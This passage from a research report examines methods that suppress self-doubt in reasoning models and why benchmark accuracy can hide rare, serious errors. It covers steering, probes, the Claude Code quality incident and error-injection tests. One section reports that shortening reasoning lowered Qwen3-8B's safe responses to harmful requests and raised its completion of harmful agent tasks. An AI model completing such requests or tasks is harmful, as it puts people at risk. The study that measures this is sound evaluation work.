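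Zhang trained programs to decide from a model's first answer whether the model should revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% when the model never revised, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the program decided. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while letting the program decide left it at 56.1%. For each combination of model and task, Zhang also chose whether to never revise, always revise or let the program decide. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy did worse than never revising. These results are exploratory, because Zhang couldn't confirm for every combination that the test questions hadn't been used to set up the policy.

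### Looking for the useful checks with VERS

VERS steers a model away from doubt at every paragraph break. Vitenko tried to modify it to spare the useful checks. To label which checks were useful, Vitenko collected 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B to harder MATH problems and found 43,539 doubt episodes in them. Each episode starts with a paragraph that opens with a marker such as "Wait" and lasts at most four paragraphs. A program interrupted the model before and after each episode and made it answer.

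| Answer before and after | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1.8% |
| Right, then the same right answer | 41.4% |
| Wrong, then still wrong | 55.6% |
| Right, then wrong | 1.2% |

In the rule's terms, d is about 3.1% and q about 2.8%, so an average episode barely does more good than harm. These figures probably understate the value of checking. A wrong answer in the middle of a solution may only mean the model hasn't finished, and a check may lead to a correction more than four paragraphs later. Vitenko also cautions that a check may prevent a later error even when it leaves a right answer unchanged.

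The model's activations contain some information about which checks are useful. A probe on the activation just before a doubt paragraph distinguished corrective episodes from those that kept a right answer, with an AUC of 0.75. A second probe, applied at every paragraph break, predicted whether a corrective episode would start next, with an AUC of 0.84. The second probe's task may be easier, since many paragraph breaks come before ordinary working.

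Vitenko first tried to build a steering vector only from episodes where the model kept a right answer, hoping it wouldn't suppress corrective checks. But this vector pointed in almost exactly the same direction as one built from corrective episodes. On 400 hard problems, steering with it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and saved 30.2% of tokens, compared with 3.3 points and 29.5% for the usual vector. Averaging the activations in this way didn't capture what distinguishes useful checks from useless ones.

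The second attempt kept the usual vector, but when the second probe predicted a corrective check at a paragraph break, steering was turned off for that break and the next three. For comparison, Vitenko also turned steering off at random for about the same share of breaks. On another 400 hard problems, accuracy was 86.75% with the probe and 87.75% with random timing, a difference that could be chance. The probe saved fewer tokens, 20.1% compared with 29.5%.

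A count of the episodes in a sample of these solutions helps to explain the result:

| Steering | Corrective episodes per solution | Episodes that kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| VERS throughout | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| VERS with random gaps | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| VERS with gaps chosen by the probe | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The probe preserved twice as many corrective episodes as the random gaps did, but also 2.6 times as many useless ones. It often turned steering off at the start of a long run of doubt, most of which changed nothing. More surprisingly, the extra corrective episodes didn't improve accuracy. The model may have reached many of those right answers anyway, or the test may have been too small to detect a gain.

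### Why a fairly good detector fails

An AUC of 0.84 sounds useful, but corrective checks are so rare that most of the detector's alarms are false. They followed only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks. Vitenko set the probe to respond at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores, and on new solutions it caught 36.6% of the corrective checks. For 10,000 paragraph breaks, this works out as follows:

| | Corrective check follows | No corrective check follows | Total |
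|---|---|---|---|
| Probe responds | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |
| Probe doesn't respond | 32 | 8,968 | 9,000 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the probe's alarms are correct, and it still misses almost two-thirds of the checks it is meant to protect. Vitenko didn't measure the first figure directly, but it can be roughly estimated from the other figures.

Changing the setting only trades false alarms for missed checks, or the reverse. Suppose a stricter setting responds at 100 breaks and catches 6 of the 50 corrective checks, so it gives 94 false alarms and misses 44 useful checks. A looser one might catch 45 by responding at 4,500 breaks, but the program would then leave nearly half the reasoning unsteered and lose much of the saving. The earlier test for a rare heart condition had the same problem.

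However, a false alarm only wastes some tokens, because the model reasons as it normally would, while a miss may let an error through. When an error would be serious, a developer should therefore accept many false alarms for each corrective check the probe preserves, even if little of the token saving remains.

### Using a record of past checks

Long and colleagues had more success by looking up what similar checks had achieved before. They built the record in advance:

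1. They collected a model's solutions to AIME and AMC problems from before 2023.
2. GPT-5 picked out each sentence that started a recheck.
3. GPT-5 read the text around the sentence and labelled the recheck necessary if it led to a correction and unnecessary if it changed nothing.

This produced the 10,000 labelled rechecks mentioned earlier. When the model works on a new problem, the method follows these steps:

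1. A small classifier detects that the model has started a recheck.
2. A search program takes the text just before it and finds the 30 most similar cases in the record, mainly by matching words and symbols.
3. If more than 80% of those cases were unnecessary, the program inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking and that it should move on.
4. The program then ignores any rechecks in the next three steps, so that it doesn't keep interrupting.

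An inserted sentence usually worked if it was firm and directed the model to the next step, but "No need to check" could lead the model to start the same check again and again.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the share of tokens saved:

| Problems | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −1.7, 9.0% | +1.3, 6.8% | +4.2, 9.5% |
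| AIME 2025 | +2.3, 6.1% | −2.9, 7.4% | −2.9, 5.7% |
| AMC 2023 | +3.1, 14.8% | −0.6, 4.7% | −2.5, 10.9% |
| MATH-500 | +1.4, 16.8% | −0.8, 12.5% | 0.0, 15.4% |
| OlympiadBench | −0.6, 7.1% | −1.1, 9.2% | +1.6, 9.3% |
| Average | +0.5, 8.6% | −0.9, 7.8% | +0.6, 8.9% |

According to the paper's summary, the method saves up to 20.3% of tokens at comparable accuracy. In the detailed results, that figure comes from suppressing every detected recheck on MATH-500, which lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.6 points. The selective method saved at most 16.8% of tokens, and 8% to 9% on average.

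With the selective method, average accuracy stayed within a point of the original for all three models, but the individual results are noisy. Each model attempted the 40 AMC problems four times, so Qwen3-8B's 3.1-point gain on them amounts to five more correct answers in 160 attempts. The comparison with full suppression is more convincing. The selective method was more accurate in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, by an average of about 2 points, and its token saving was only 3 to 4 points smaller.

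That doesn't prove that the record identifies the right checks. The selective method also suppresses fewer checks, and any method that suppresses fewer should lose less accuracy. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with suppressing the same number of checks at random. Long and colleagues don't report one, though this kind of comparison exposed the weakness of Vitenko's probe.

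The method's task may also have been easier than the probe's. The method applies only to rechecks of intermediate results, not to changes of strategy, and these rechecks correct errors more often than VERS's doubt episodes do.

### What the record cannot cover

A search for similar text finds steps of the same kind, but they may not contain the same mistake. In the syringe example, the model writes 14 × 12 = 158 and starts a recheck. The program would look up earlier rechecks of short multiplications, and it would probably have found much the same cases if the model had written the correct answer, 168. Most of those rechecks probably confirmed a right result, so the program could suppress this one even though it was needed.

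The labels have a related weakness. Long and colleagues told GPT-5 to count a recheck as unnecessary if the claim stayed the same afterwards, even if the claim was wrong. If a model always misreads a certain kind of problem and never catches the mistake when it rechecks, all its rechecks on those problems will be recorded as unnecessary. The program can't distinguish these problems, which need a better check, from problems the model always gets right, which need none.

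Thirty cases are also too few to rule out rare corrections. If 5% of checks of a certain kind correct an error, a random sample of 30 will include no corrections about one time in five, since 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21. The program also suppresses a check when as many as 5 of the 30 similar ones led to a correction. If one in six such checks prevented a wrong final answer, and harmful reversals were rare, a one-cent check would pay for itself whenever a mistake cost more than about six cents. In practice a check is worth less than this, because the model may correct an intermediate error later or never use the faulty result. But the 80% cutoff is the same however much harm a mistake would do.

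Long and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they made the cutoff stricter, up to about 95%, while the token saving shrank quickly between 70% and 90%. A developer could set a stricter cutoff for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

The record covers only competition mathematics. It has no cases of a model checking a drug dose, a legal citation or a command that would delete files, so the closest match by wording could be misleading. A developer could build a separate record for each field, but labelling the checks would be harder in fields without an answer key. The record also goes out of date, because once the program suppresses a kind of check, the model produces few new examples of what that check would have found. To keep the record current, the developer would have to let some of those checks run at random.

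## Why benchmark accuracy can hide rare, serious errors

Developers usually judge a method of suppressing a model's self-checks by the model's average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. That average may change very little even if the model gets much worse at a small group of questions, or starts making a few mistakes that do far more harm than the rest.

### A few hard questions among many easy ones

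VERS cost Qwen3-1.7B 8.2 points of accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems and nothing on the easiest. Suppose a company's users ask 95 easy questions for every 5 hard ones, and a method has the same effects on them. The average loss is:

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 8.2 = 0.41 points

That means 41 more wrong answers in 10,000. All 41 are on the 500 hard questions, so the method causes a wrong answer on about one hard question in 12. On MATH-500, where 27% of the problems are at the hardest level, accuracy fell by about 3 points on average. The same method can therefore seem to do little or much harm, depending on the mix of questions.

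Such a loss is also hard to notice on a small test. If 25 of 500 test questions are hard, an 8.2-point loss on them means about two more wrong answers, which a tester could easily attribute to chance.

A higher average score can also hide a decline in one subject. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared older and newer versions of two open models on 2,000 exam questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but got worse at physics. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 but got worse at law. A law firm that switched to Qwen3 because of its higher average would have got a worse model for its own work.

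The measured drop in accuracy can be larger on easy questions than on hard ones. Vitenko reported results separately for the 997 GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B had solved in all four earlier attempts and for the other 322. VERS lowered accuracy by 1.03 points on the easy group and by 0.16 on the harder one, though the second figure is uncertain by about 2 points in either direction. The model already answered 99.1% of the easy questions correctly, so its score on them could fall much further than it could rise.

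Averages can also hide gains. *ExpThink* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that shortens a model's reasoning. After training, the word "Wait" was 86% less frequent, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose by 2.9 points at level 3 and 6.3 points at level 4. *ExpThink* attributes this to training that puts more weight on being right, and less on being brief, when the model seldom solves a problem. Less checking therefore does not inevitably cause large losses on hard problems.

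### Small losses near 100%

VERS lowered the largest model's accuracy by 0.8 points, from 99.2% to 98.4%, but this doubled its wrong answers from about 13 to about 26 in 1,600 attempts. The 95% interval for the loss was 0.2 to 1.4 points, so the true error rate could have risen by as little as a quarter or nearly tripled.

The same loss in points means very different things at different levels of accuracy:

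| Accuracy before | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after a 2-point loss | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52% | 1.04 times |
| 90% | 10% | 12% | 1.2 times |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 3 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 21 times |

People tend to rely more on a model that is nearly always right and to check its answers less often, so a 2-point loss could do the most damage in the bottom rows.

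A benchmark that a model has almost mastered is a poor test of whether the model has become worse at correcting its errors, because few of its questions are hard enough for the model to need to check its work. The same model's score fell by 5.6 points on competition problems.

### Trivial and serious errors count the same

Every wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount, however serious the consequences. Miscounting the days until a ward runs out of syringes lowers the score as much as telling a man with a heart attack to take antacids, though the first mistake may lead to an urgent order and the second may kill him.

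The invented figures below compare two versions of a model on 10,000 questions. A minor error causes $1 of harm and a serious one causes $10,000.

| | All checks | Fewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 299 | 247 |
| Serious errors | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Total harm | $10,299 | $30,247 |

The version with fewer checks is more accurate but causes almost three times as much harm. This could happen if most of the removed checks had been making right answers to simple questions wrong, while a few had been catching dangerous advice.

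Whether a check is worth the computation depends on H, the harm of a wrong answer. A developer who looks only at accuracy is in effect giving H the same value for every question. Most tests of suppression methods have used competition mathematics, where this does no damage because nobody acts on the answers. Their results therefore don't show whether suppression adds errors on questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

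### New errors that new successes cancel out

A model can also lose some right answers and gain about as many others, which leaves its accuracy almost unchanged. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) traces the study of such changes to research on model updates by Yan and colleagues, who examined them in image recognition in 2021, and Xie and colleagues, who then introduced the term "negative flip" for language models. A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that become negative flips.

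*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) applied this way of counting to compressed models, mainly quantized ones. Quantization saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely. Across seven tests, six quantization schemes changed accuracy by 2% or less, but all except one produced many flips in both directions, up to 13.6% of answers. On GSM8K, which requires multi-step reasoning, 8-bit and 4-bit versions flipped 12% to 30% of answers.

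Random damage to a model fixes about as many answers as it breaks. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between the model's two most likely options. The margin tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so a slight disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. On a question with four options, a changed wrong answer also has a roughly one-in-three or better chance of becoming right.

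Later studies found the same pattern after other kinds of change. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts for two smaller models and tracked each test question. They use two measures:

net change = newly right − newly wrong

churn = newly right + newly wrong

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied quantized versions of Clef, a model from Cloudflare that picks one option from a fixed list. The table combines results from both studies:

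| Change | Questions | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, general knowledge (GPT-4o-mini) | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| New prompt, legal classification (GPT-4o-mini) | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| New prompt, privacy (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 4-bit version of Clef | 31,275 | 430 | 436 | −6 |

Clef's accuracy fell by only 0.02 points, yet 436 decisions got worse. The privacy result shows that a change can also bring gains without new errors.

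None of these changes removed checks from a chain of thought, but suppressing self-doubt can flip answers in both directions because it prevents harmful reversals as well as corrections. If a developer removes checks that would have fixed 150 answers and spoiled 150 others, accuracy stays the same. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) reports that training a model to reason more briefly raised its overall accuracy on MATH-500, but a small share of its right answers became wrong because the shorter reasoning sometimes left out useful steps.

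Swapping 150 errors for 150 others doesn't change a model's mathematics score, but it can matter a great deal in practice. The new errors may be more serious, or they may affect people who had tested the model on their own tasks and had good reason to trust it.

Some answers flip for reasons other than the change under study. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted identical servers and compared the model's choices on 2,400 questions. As many as 22 choices changed, even though the model was the same. The 4-bit versions differed from the originals on 84 to 139 choices, so quantization clearly had an effect too.

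Chance is a bigger problem when a model picks its tokens at random, as reasoning models normally do, so Cacioli asked each question ten times and counted a change only if it was larger than the usual variation between runs. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse, and the net gain was only 1.6 points. For the Qwen update, however, the number of questions that got worse was no higher than shuffling the two versions' results could produce.

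If Cacioli had run each question only once, the results for the Llama models would have missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they did show would have been noise. Suppose a model used to answer a question correctly nine times in ten and now does so six times in ten. A single run of each version will often produce two correct answers, even though the chance of an error has quadrupled.

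A developer who knows that some answers will get worse may still not know which ones. Sheng and Lu tested whether signals such as the model's confidence, or the difference between the two versions' probabilities, could predict negative flips. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparisons between versions helped more often with hard mathematics and code. No signal was best in every case, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. They switched reasoning off in the one model that had it, so they didn't test signals from a long chain of thought, which might predict negative flips better.

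### What a non-inferiority margin allows

When medical researchers test a cheaper or gentler treatment, they often don't expect it to work better than the existing one. They set a non-inferiority margin, like the one for VERS, to make sure that it isn't much worse. Because the whole 95% interval has to stay within the margin, this is stricter than looking for a statistically significant loss, which a small test can easily fail to find. Vitenko's results with a 2-point margin show how the two approaches differ:

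| Test of VERS | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.82 | −1.42 to −0.21 | Yes | Yes |
| 400 mathematics problems, half strength | −1.62 | −3.00 to −0.31 | Yes | No |
| MATH-500 | −3.05 | −4.40 to −1.70 | Yes | No |
| Reasoning after an answer has settled | −0.3 | −3.2 to +2.7 | No | No |

The bottom row has the smallest estimated loss, and the difference is not statistically significant, but the test was so imprecise that the true loss could exceed 3 points. VERS almost certainly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, but it still met the requirement, which allows a small loss.

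Whether a 2-point loss in accuracy is acceptable depends on the task. For a service that gives a million answers a day, it could mean up to 20,000 more wrong answers daily. Small losses can also add up. If a developer makes five changes, compares each version only with the one before it, and loses 1 point each time, every change could pass the 2-point limit while the model loses 5 points in total.

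A method can stay within a 2-point accuracy margin while making rare, serious errors much more common. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of 10,000 answers, and suppressing checks raises this to 3 in 10,000. Accuracy falls by 0.02 points, a hundredth of the margin. Even if dangerous advice became 100 times as common, affecting 1 answer in 100, accuracy would fall by only about 1 point, and the method would still be within the margin on a large enough test.

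### Errors too rare to show up in a test

Suppose testers look specifically for dangerous answers and find none. They can still work out how common such answers might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model gives no dangerous answers to the 500 questions in MATH-500, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.6%, or 1 in 167. If it gives none on the full GSM8K test, which has 1,319 questions, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 440. Testers need 30,000 cases without a dangerous answer to bring this upper limit down to 1 in 10,000.

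Drug researchers use the same rule to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The review adds that researchers can apply the rule to subgroups, where the limit is much higher. If only 100 of 5,000 test questions concern chest pain and the model answers all 100 safely, the limit for chest pain is 3 in 100.

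*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters for language models too. If graders recognize only half of the dangerous answers, the upper limit on the rate of such answers doubles from 3 ÷ n to 6 ÷ n. A program that compares final answers with an answer key can mark a dangerous answer wrong, but it won't identify the danger. The test cases must also resemble real use, because 30,000 safe answers to algebra problems can't be used to set an upper limit on how often a model gives dangerous medical advice.

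A different problem arises when the model already makes serious errors with all its checks in place. The researchers in the painkiller study expected some patients to have liver problems anyway, so they added comparison groups. A developer likewise has to compare one group of answers written with the checks and another written without them. For rare events, the approximate number of cases needed in each group is:

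n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000:

n = 7.84 × 0.0004 ÷ 0.0002² ≈ 78,000

Even with 78,000 cases in each group, testers would expect only about 8 serious errors with the checks and 24 without them. Rarer errors require larger tests. Detecting a rise from 1 to 3 errors per 1,000 cases takes about 7,800 cases per group, while detecting a rise from 1 to 3 per 100,000 takes about 780,000.

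A model that makes a serious error in 3 of 10,000 answers has an 86% chance of making none on a 500-question test. Asking each question several times helps less than it seems to, because an unusual situation missing from the questions will be missing from every run.

Marking the answers is a bigger obstacle to larger tests than generating them. A doctor who spent five minutes on each answer in both groups of 78,000 would need 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. Generating those answers would cost about $17,500, assuming 5,600 tokens per answer (Qwen3-1.7B's average on MATH-500) and $20 per million tokens (the price of Claude Opus 5.5).

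### Abilities outside the benchmark

A high score on solvable mathematics problems doesn't show that a model will refuse dangerous requests or flag questions that have no right answer. Many models failed to do the latter on the altered medical questions.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, found a similar gap in models that developers had made smaller. When they used one method to remove half of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it kept about 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Scores on knowledge and reasoning were also an unreliable guide to whether a compressed model was still safe, fair and careful with private information.

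*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. It tested methods that shorten a model's reasoning. Each model received 400 harmful requests, and another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the responses were safe. The paper also tested whether models say so when the accompanying text doesn't answer a question, how they handle exam questions in 29 languages, and how much of a harmful task they complete when acting as agents.

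The table shows Zeng and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B. The two versions of L1 train a model to control the length of its reasoning, TokenSkip leaves out some tokens, and the short prompt is just an instruction to be concise. The last row is their own method, which trains the model on pairs of responses in which the better one is also shorter.

| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognized | Multilingual accuracy |
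|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| Short prompt | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

L1-Exact raised the number of unsafe responses from about 125 to 165 out of 400, but it also made the model better at recognizing unanswerable questions and working in other languages. If a developer averaged the three scores where higher is better, the average would fall from 70.2% to 68.7%. That 1.5-point drop is smaller than Vitenko's margin and would hide a 10-point loss in safety.

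The same method can harm different abilities in different models. L1-Exact barely changed the safety of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognized fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. So a developer can't rely on tests of one model to decide which abilities to check in another.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of safety. Training a model to write less may overwrite what it learned in earlier safety training, or the shorter reasoning may leave no room to reconsider a harmful request. The second explanation is relevant to self-doubt, but their length measurements fit it poorly. On the harmful requests, TokenSkip produced shorter reasoning than L1-Exact (an average of 500 tokens versus 553) but lost only 3.5 points of safety. The short prompt lengthened the reasoning by 29%, and safety still fell by 5.8 points. Length alone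 can't explain these results, and the study didn't count the checks in the models' reasoning.

Preference training gave the most balanced results. Zeng and colleagues report that it shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 19.3% while accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 rose slightly. Safety fell by 3.8 points, or 15 of the 400 requests, which is few enough that chance could explain it. The same training improved all three scores on two other models, and one of them went from 71.5% safe responses to 82.2%. Shortening a model's reasoning on easier problems therefore needn't make it much less safe. On the harder AIME problems, however, Qwen3-8B wrote 4% to 7% more tokens after the training and solved one problem fewer in each year's set of 30.

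The safety figures depend on an automated judge, Llama Guard 3. Its labels matched human reviewers' labels on 90% of a sample of 513 responses, so a 10-point difference in the figures is worth taking seriously, but a difference of a few points is not.

### How Anthropic's tests missed a loss of quality

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, two of which were meant to make the model respond faster or write less.

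On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort brought "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks." Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default. On April 7, the company reversed the decision and called it the wrong tradeoff.

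Anthropic had therefore seen a loss in its internal tests and judged it small enough to accept. A slight average loss across most tasks can hide a much larger loss on difficult ones, as in the example with 5% hard questions. Anthropic doesn't report results by difficulty, so this is only a possible explanation for why its users' experience differed from its tests.

The other deliberate change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no loss in the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16 with Claude Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

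The remaining change was an efficiency measure. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or its own use of the product, partly because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle. The company fixed it on April 10.

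The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it had trouble distinguishing the early reports from the usual variation in feedback. One widely shared analysis, apparently by an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, found that Claude was making more mistakes and reading fewer files before editing, and attributed both to a reduction in thinking (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Fortune). Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis was probably based partly on a misreading of the data, because Anthropic had only stopped showing users the full reasoning.

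Neither deliberate change specifically targeted self-doubt. A lower effort level reduces all of a model's work, and the brevity instruction limited what the model wrote to the user and between tool calls. Anthropic also reported no rare catastrophe, so the case is evidence about ordinary losses of quality, and it shows that a careful company can miss even those. If the 3% drop was in percentage points, it was 150 times as large as a rise in serious errors from 1 to 3 in 10,000.

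Users noticed the decline because it affected their everyday work. Most would never see an error that occurs once in several thousand answers, and those who did would have little reason to connect it with a change in the model's settings.

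## Tests that would reveal a loss of error correction

Testers can detect that a model has become worse at correcting itself before users notice. They can put the model in situations where something is wrong and measure how often it recovers, first with all its checks and then with some suppressed. The questions and other settings must stay the same, so that any difference comes from the suppression or from chance.

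### Planting an error

Error injection means planting a mistake in a model's reasoning to test whether the model corrects it. In the syringe problem, a tester could cut the chain of thought after "14 × 12 = 158" and have each version of the model continue from there 100 times. If the normal version reaches the right answer, 7 days, in 80 continuations and the suppressed version in 55, suppression has lowered the recovery rate by 25 percentage points. The tester should also have both versions continue from the correct figure, 168, because a version that treats every step as suspect would often correct the planted mistake but also change right answers to wrong ones.

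Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the work of seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model changed a detail, such as 1.5 to 15, and the first model then finished the solution. These are some of the results on GSM8K, the school-level word problems:

| Model | Accuracy without a planted error | Accuracy with one |
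|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 solved the same share of the unaltered problems, so ordinary accuracy did not show how differently they handled mistakes. After a planted error, R1 was right twice as often as Llama 3.3.

The style of the text matters as well as the error. QwQ's accuracy fell to 24.0% when it had to continue another model's altered text instead of its own, and Silver and colleagues noticed that it often didn't check its work as usual in those cases. A tester should therefore plant errors in text written by the model under test. Ideally, some of that text should come from the normal version and some from the suppressed one, since a suppressed model may start checking its work again when it continues a chain full of "Wait".

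von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much better recovery. They altered the reasoning of nine open models in seven ways, including wrong steps, invented facts and random characters, and had each model continue eight times. Most models recovered almost every time. Sentences expressing doubt became more common right after the change and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

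Accuracy dropped most consistently when another model reworded the reasoning so far, keeping its content and adding no errors. The rewording happened to remove most of the doubtful phrases. Doubt then appeared in 7.6% of the following sentences, compared with 15.3% in unaltered reasoning. When the rewording came early, four of five models wrote about 60% less. This is the closest the experiment came to suppressing self-doubt, and it suggests that wording alone can make a model stop sooner and get more answers wrong.

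The near-perfect recovery elsewhere could hide weaker error correction. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so their results don't show what happens on problems at the edge of a model's ability. Their main measure also counts a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations are right. If suppression lowered a model's chance of recovering from 95% to 80%, the model would fail four times as often, but the share of problems that count as robust would fall only from almost 100% to 94%. A tester comparing two versions of a model should instead compare the share of all continuations that are right.

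*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models recovered poorly from an error at the start of their reasoning. The researchers took a model's summary of a correct solution to an AIME problem, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the start of a new chain of thought. They then made an altered version by changing the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. One model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% right after the correct start and 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

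The problems were harder than those in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, and the false number came at the end of a complete and otherwise sound argument, so the models had little reason to start again. Yet on the same team's separate benchmark of faulty first steps, accuracy fell by at most 11.4%. Recovery rates depend so much on how testers plant the error that a single figure, such as "this model recovers 80% of the time", means little. Comparing two versions of a model on the same planted errors is more informative.

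### A large loss behind a small drop in accuracy

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* how much a standard benchmark can miss. For each question, they had GPT-5 write a short opening with an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning. Models often reached the right answer anyway. The team subtracted the activations recorded during ordinary correct runs from those recorded during these answers, and called the average difference the critique vector. Adding it made models better at finding errors, and subtracting it made them worse.

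The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Test | Vector subtracted | Unchanged | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with planted errors | just above 50% | 77% | nearly 90% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |

A developer who tested the weakened model only on MATH-500 would see a loss of 0.8 points, but the model also recovered from about a third fewer planted errors. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests use different questions. Accuracy on unaltered GSM8K also fell, from 57.7% to 50.8%, but those figures are hard to interpret because Phan and colleagues elsewhere report 95.8% for the same model on GSM8K.

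The team also asked models to find mistakes in written solutions. In one problem, a caterer has enough hot dogs for half of his 36 guests to have two each, which implies 54 hot dogs if the others have one. The proposed solution counted only 36. An unchanged 32-billion-parameter model identified the false premise, but with the vector subtracted, it accepted the premise and marked the solution correct. This is one example, and the paper doesn't measure how often it happens. Across all such problems, subtracting the vector lowered every model's accuracy, usually by a few points. Adding it sometimes made a model report errors in correct solutions.

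In the 32-billion-parameter model, the words that this vector promotes most strongly include "Wait", "but" and "however", and the NoWait ban covers the first two. Although developers would not subtract this vector to save tokens, a token-saving method that pushes a model away from such words could plausibly weaken the same ability, so they should run this test on the method they plan to use.

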